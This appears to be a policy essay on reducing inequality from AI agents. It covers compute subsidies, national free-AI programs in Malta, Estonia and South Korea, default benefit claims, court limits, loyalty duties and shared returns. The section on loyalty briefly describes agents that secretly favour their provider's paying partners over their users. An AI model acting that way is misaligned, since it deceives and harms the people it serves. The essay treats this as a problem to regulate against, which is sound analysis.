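A subsidy for one basic agent doesn't stop richer people from running many more. On a podcast in 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power that they could use, sell or donate to something like cancer research.

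The cost depends on the size of the share. Suppose one H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, and the US government gives some chip time to each of 340 million people:

| Chip time per person | Cost per person, per year | Total cost, per year | Chips running all the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes a week | $17 | $6 billion | 0.3 million |
| 1 hour a week | $104 | $35 billion | 2.0 million |
| 1 hour a day | $730 | $248 billion | 14.2 million |

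Providing the access in the last row would take most of the world's roughly 16 million chips. An equal share of all those chips would give each person on Earth about 20 minutes of one chip's time a week, worth $35 a year.

An hour a week on an H100 would still be useful. *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) estimates the capacity of a public service from Nvidia's benchmarks, in which the newer B200 chip generates about 10,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model. If an H100 generates 4,000 a second, an hour produces about 14 million tokens, though the largest models would produce far fewer.

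This design addresses differences in what people can spend, and it helps most when someone would otherwise have nothing. If Ana has no compute and Ben buys four hours, she has no chance in a contest that depends only on compute. If each then receives one free hour, her chance rises to 17% under the contest formula. Ben is still far ahead, and he may also use his hours better.

A fixed allowance would also lose relative value quickly. The world's compute tripled in 2025, so an hour a week would have shrunk to a third of its share that year. A fixed percentage of all compute, which is closer to what Altman described, would grow with the total.

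Some economists would prefer to give people the $104 in cash. Many poor people might sell their compute anyway, and a ban on selling it would leave some of it unused. Compute is better than cash mainly if its price can jump suddenly or if owners might refuse to sell it to some people. Another objection, from Sharp and colleagues, is that redistributing compute could take it away from large projects that benefit everyone. Unless the government owns the chips, it would also be paying the companies that do, which could make the largest owners richer.

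### National programs in 2025 and 2026

Several governments have begun giving people AI services directly. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Malta to bring ChatGPT Plus, its $20 plan, to all Maltese citizens. Under the official terms in *AI for All*, however, people get a free 12-month subscription only if they have an active electronic identity account and complete three modules of an online course.

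After seven weeks, more than 29,000 people had started Malta's "AI għal Kulħadd" course and 15,839 had finished it, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for 'AI għal Kulħadd' programme* (2026). Those who finished could choose a subscription to either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal. By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma' OpenAI*. About 6% of Malta's roughly half a million residents aged 14 or over, the minimum age for the course, had therefore earned a subscription in under six months.

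This is a fast start for a voluntary course. Requiring the course may give people some of the skill they need, but it also excludes anyone who doesn't enroll or finish. If the people who finish resemble those who took free courses from Harvard and MIT, the subscriptions will go mostly to people who were already doing well. The minister's published totals don't break participants down by education or income, so they don't show whether this is happening. The government has also refused to publish its contract with OpenAI, although the minister offered to show it confidentially to an opposition politician.

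Estonia started in schools, where its AI Leap program gave nearly 20,000 tenth and eleventh graders free access to ChatGPT, according to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*. Teachers seem to have benefited in the first year. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a summary of an OpenAI report on AI in education, describes a survey in which 794 of 828 teachers used AI in their work. Those who estimated the time it saved them reported an average of 1.8 hours a week.

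The 182 students who rated the program's learning app were less impressed, giving it an average of 3.07 out of 5. OpenAI, which supplies ChatGPT to the program, acknowledges that neither use nor satisfaction proves that students learned anything. The report includes no measurements of learning, but OpenAI recommends independent evaluations that suppliers can't block.

Equal access also did not produce equal use across Estonian schools. A participant in the program's student scheme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools in early 2026 and was most surprised by the differences between schools. In some, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password (Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026)). A free license does little for students who can't log in, though five schools are too few to represent the country.

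Malaysia is offering free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). Young adults tend to use AI more than older people, so a program limited to them could widen the gap between age groups.

### South Korea's agent for everyone

South Korea has the most ambitious plan: it is due to launch free AI services for all of its roughly 51 million residents on 15 December 2026. The aims include overcoming the digital divide and relying less on foreign platforms (CNA's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year*, 2026). The phone companies SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao lead the three teams that built the services. The services will include ordinary chatbots and agents connected to government systems (The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project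 to be launched on Dec. 15*, 2026). The government wants every citizen to have a personal agent from 2027.

Besides lowering prices, the plan will let people ask for reservations and payments through messaging apps, text messages and phone calls (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*). A person who can make a phone call already has most of the skill this requires. The plan also has three operators, so people who dislike one service can try another. Sharp and colleagues warn that if a government guarantees access through a single provider, it could lock people in and weaken competition.

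The services may not match the best commercial ones. The science minister told the cabinet that their technology would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). That should be enough for errands such as requesting a tax certificate.

Capacity is another concern. The government planned to supply each operator with 256 B200 chips. Nam calculates that these could serve about 18.4 million people a day if each asked four questions and got 500-token answers, with use concentrated at peak times. Agents need much more capacity. If each person's agent wrote 50,000 tokens a day, 25 times as much, the same chips could serve only about 740,000 people.

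By the same arithmetic, an agent for each of South Korea's 51 million residents would require about 18,000 chips. If a B200 costs $4 an hour to run, the total would be $620 million a year, or $12 per person. A model ten times as expensive to run would cost $120 per person, and the tokens that agents read would add to the bill. South Korea could afford this, though "free and unlimited" access would be hard to sustain if some people ran agents all day. According to InternetUA's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the science ministry had not disclosed the program's cost or set a target for the number of users.

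Surveillance is the most serious objection to public agents. South Korea's service will detect users' locations, and President Lee Jae Myung has suggested paying people a "data dividend" for sharing records of how they use AI. An agent connected to tax and health systems could show the government what people earn, where they go and what worries them. Having private companies run the agents doesn't remove this danger if officials can demand their records. People would need legal limits on what the state may see, and the right to reach the same services through another agent.

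Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, points out that a government can create access by deciding to, but what people gain also depends on how AI changes their work and the decisions others make about them. He says South Korea has yet to build the capacity to evaluate those effects. It could start by comparing how much people in different income groups use AI, and what results they get, from the first month.

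Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to help them pursue their own goals, even if other people have stronger agents. This standard is demanding because people must be able to use the agent effectively as well as have it.

### Agents that act unless people say no

An agent that looks for unclaimed benefits could also fill in the claims and submit them unless its user objects.

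The best evidence that automatic enrollment can narrow gaps comes from pensions. In 1998, a large American company stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its retirement plan and began enrolling them automatically, with 3% of their pay going into savings unless they opted out. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of employees hired after the change took part, compared with about half of those hired in the year before. Participation rose most among groups that had been least likely to join, such as young and low-paid workers, so the gaps between groups narrowed.

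Most new participants kept both the 3% rate and the cautious fund the company had chosen, though some would probably have saved more if they had decided for themselves. The long-run effect may also be small. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine retirement plans and found that automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, partly because people left their jobs and withdrew the money.

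Defaults also work for public benefits. Massachusetts used to enroll people automatically if they qualified for free health insurance but hadn't picked a plan. When the state stopped, enrollment fell by 33%, according to Shepard and Wagner's *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* The extra step of choosing a plan disproportionately excluded young, healthy and economically disadvantaged people.

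This design reduces inequality in both uptake and skill. Running the agent should cost little compared with the additional benefits the government would have to pay. If the government already has all the information it needs, it could send the money without an agent. An agent is more useful when the information is scattered among an employer, a landlord and several offices.

An agent that finds benefits people are owed can also be used to find debts to collect from them. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used averaged income data to accuse hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money. The method was unlawful, and many of the debts did not exist. A claims agent should therefore work only for the person claiming, and the law should stop the government from using the agent's data to look for debts.

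Defaults also give power to whoever sets them. Submitting a claim is easy to undo, but moving a user's savings or accepting a settlement may not be. Users should have to approve actions that are hard to undo, even if some users miss out as a result.

### Guided use and human help

When a default is too risky, guidance can make it easier for people to choose for themselves. The roadmap in Anand and Idan's experiment did this for beginners.

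A field experiment suggests that helping people complete a task can achieve much more than telling them about it. Staff at the tax preparation company H&R Block helped low-income families apply for college financial aid, filling in much of the form from their tax returns. Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012) found that 36% of high school seniors in these families completed two years of college within three years, compared with 28% of similar students whose families did not get this help. Families that received only information did no better than those that received nothing.

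In the other, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but weren't receiving it. Over nine months, 6% of those who weren't contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received information and 18% of those who also received help by phone. The help cost about $60 per additional enrollee, compared with about $20 for information alone.

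Agents could provide much of this help more cheaply. But in Pennsylvania, the people who enrolled because they were contacted were less needy on average than those who enrolled without any contact, so even personal help may miss the people who need it most. Someone who has no phone, can't read well or distrusts officials may need help in person. Libraries and community centers could offer this while helping people set up an agent, though it would cost more and take longer than handing out subscriptions.

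### Rules for lawsuits, bargaining and other contests

Better access can't ensure a fair contest if one side can always buy more. Rules that limit both sides may work better, and some courts already have them. In California's small claims courts, lawyers generally can't represent either side at the hearing. A person who has filed more than 12 claims in the past year pays a higher fee, and most people may file no more than two claims a year for over $2,500 each.

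A small claims court could go further by giving both sides the same agent, with the same compute and separate confidential sessions. In the earlier example, Ana had 11 units of effort, and Ben could cut her chance of winning from 44% to 17% by buying 40 more units. A court can't stop him from using other agents, but it can limit how much each side may submit. If that limit meant that at most 20 units of each side's effort could affect the result, Ana's chance would be 11/(11 + 20), or 35%.

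The court would have to pay for the agents, although this should be cheap compared with a judge's time. Because both sides would use the same agent, neither may notice if it gets a law wrong, so people should be free to check its work with another model. When a citizen sues the government, an independent body would have to run the agents.

Limits on automated filings would address court backlogs. A fee that rises with the number of claims would slow a company that files thousands while costing a tenant with one claim nothing extra. Companies might avoid the fee by filing through subsidiaries, and a strict limit could delay valid claims. A court could instead require a named person to confirm that they have checked each claim, which would make mass filing more expensive without capping it.

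These rules are open to the "levelling down" objection, that it is wrong to make one person worse off if nobody else benefits. The objection is strong when the work creates something valuable. Limiting a medical researcher's agents would make patients worse off, and Sharp and colleagues warn that caps on agents could hold back innovation. The objection is weaker in contests where most of the effort cancels out. In the $8,000 dispute, each side spent $2,000 when they were evenly matched. If a court limited both to $500, their chances would stay the same and each would save $1,500.

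A marketplace could match buyers and sellers whose agents bargain about equally well, as chess tournaments match players by rating. But Ana could then lose a sale that would have left her better off, just because the buyer had a stronger agent. In the bicycle example, she gained $18 even with a weak agent, and would have gained nothing without a deal. A better option would be for the marketplace to lend the person with the weaker agent a stronger one for that negotiation. The cost would be small relative to the price of a car but probably too large for a bicycle, where a fixed price might be simpler.

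Disclosing agent quality would be cheaper. Project Deal suggested that most people can't tell how well their agent bargains, but an independent tester could report what share of the possible gain each agent wins for its user. The tester would need to change the scenarios often, since companies could otherwise train their agents for the test. The score should help Ana choose an agent, but her agent shouldn't have to reveal its quality to a car dealer, whose own agent could open with a higher price if it knew hers was weak. Disclosure wouldn't help her afford a better agent, though.

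### Loyalty and the freedom to switch

An agent can be free, easy to use and good at negotiating, yet still favor its provider over its user. One remedy is to make loyalty to the user a legal duty. Pattison and colleagues note that the law already imposes duties of loyalty, care and obedience on people who act for others. A human agent who secretly takes a commission from the other side violates these duties, and a similar rule could apply to an AI agent's provider.

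A regulator could look for violations of the law by sending agents thousands of identical shopping requests and checking whether they favor companies that pay the provider. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that providers could train even small models to protect their users' secrets, so part of the duty looks technically feasible. Providers might still argue over what a user's interests are, for example when someone asks for help with an unwise purchase. The risk of lawsuits could also make agents too cautious, or drive out small companies that can't afford the legal costs.

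People also need to be able to leave their provider. In the earlier example, a new agent took six months to learn Ana's habits, so switching cost her $120. If she could take her agent's memory with her and the new one needed only a month, switching would cost her $20. Over three years, her provider could then exploit her for only about 56 cents a month, rather than about $3, before leaving became worthwhile.

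Pattison and colleagues cite two American proposals. The ACCESS Act of 2025 aims to let people move their data between platforms and use competing platforms together. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act, whose full name refers to access, gatekeepers and nondiscriminatory transfer. Regulators might also be able to use existing consumer law against a platform that secretly blocks agents while claiming to offer normal access, although American courts have recently restricted regulators' power to make broad new rules.

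Open standards would let agents from different companies deal with one another, much as people with different email providers can exchange messages. Without such standards, a large provider could restrict its agent to businesses that join its own marketplace, then charge those businesses for access to its users, as app stores charge developers. The owner of a closed marketplace can, however, screen out fraudulent sellers and compensate customers when something goes wrong. An open system would need other ways to do both, such as independent ratings and insurance.

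Switching and open standards limit providers' power over users, but they do little for someone who can't afford a good agent from any provider. They also create security risks, because a file containing everything an agent knows about Ana would be valuable to a thief. A poor standard could also slow innovation if every company had to keep following it.

### Public compute and shared returns

Even if people can switch agents easily, the same few companies may own the computers behind every agent. Goodman proposes treating compute more like other essential infrastructure, with rules that require its owners to serve customers without discrimination. She also wants companies to disclose how much compute they control, who gets to use it (including the companies themselves), and on what terms.

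She suggests a third measure, "civic compute credits", under which companies building data centers would set aside some capacity for nonprofits, local governments and schools. American cable companies once had to reserve channels for public use in a similar way. One percent of the compute in the world's data centers would be about 160,000 chips, worth $2.8 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour. That could pay for hundreds of projects the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, which cost millions of dollars each.

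Public compute would do more to check large companies if independent investigators could use it. A university or consumer group could search for hidden bias in agents that millions of people use. No single user has a good reason to pay for that search. Existing public efforts mostly serve researchers. The federal government has started to pool compute for science through the National AI Research Resource, and New York has created a shared facility called Empire AI.

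The main objections are that a set-aside would raise the cost of building data centers, and that officials might give the compute to their allies. Public hardware also ages quickly. Investigators with plenty of chips would still need good models to run on them. For now, those would probably be open models a few months behind the best private ones.

Governments could also share the profits from AI. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. It would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and would also tax private land. Every adult would receive money and shares from the fund.

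If the public kept the shares, it would own 1 − 0.975^*n* of each company after *n* years, or about 22% after ten. This would directly reduce the inequality that comes from compounding returns, and it wouldn't depend on anyone's skill with agents. If the shares carried votes, the public could also gain some control over the companies.

Altman's proposal would let people receive the shares individually, and they might then sell them. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership soon became highly concentrated. A collective fund like Norway's avoids this problem because individuals have no shares to sell, but its managers or the government would control the shareholder votes. A government that owned large stakes in the AI companies might also become less willing to regulate them.

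Alaska provides some evidence of how such payments affect work. Since 1982, the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part time. The dividend is much smaller than a wage, so this is weak evidence about a society in which most people live on dividends.

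A tax like this could also slow innovation. If a company's yearly profit is 5% of its market value, a 2.5% tax on that value takes half the profit. Companies might invest less or move to another country, as Trammell and Patel fear. A lower rate would reduce the problem but also the payments. An agreement among countries would help too, but it would be hard to negotiate.

### Which designs address which causes

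The evidence on uptake is strongest for defaults, but only where an agent can safely act on its own. The evidence for subsidies is also fairly good, but most of the rules for contests, loyalty and ownership have not been tested with agents. In the table, "strong" and "some" are judgments about how much each design could reduce a cause of inequality if it worked as intended. A dash means little or no effect, and "worse" means the design could increase the inequality.

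| Design | Uptake | Users' skill | Spending power | Unequal contests | Compounding gains | Disloyal agents | Owners' power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free basic agent | Some | – | Some | – | – | Worse | Worse |
| Subsidized plan | Some | – | Some | – | – | – | Worse |
| Equal compute | Some | – | Strong | Some | Some | – | Worse |
| Public agent from several operators | Some | Some | Some | – | – | Some | Some |
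| Claims by default | Strong | Strong | – | – | – | – | – |
| Guidance and human help | Some | Some | – | – | – | – | – |
| Same agent and limits in court | – | Some | Strong | Strong | Some | – | – |
| Disclosure of agent quality | – | Some | – | Some | – | Some | – |
| Legal duty of loyalty | – | – | – | – | – | Strong | Some |
| Portability and open standards | – | – | – | – | – | Some | Some |
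| Public compute | – | – | Some | – | – | Some | Some |
| Shared returns | – | – | Some | – | Strong | – | Some |
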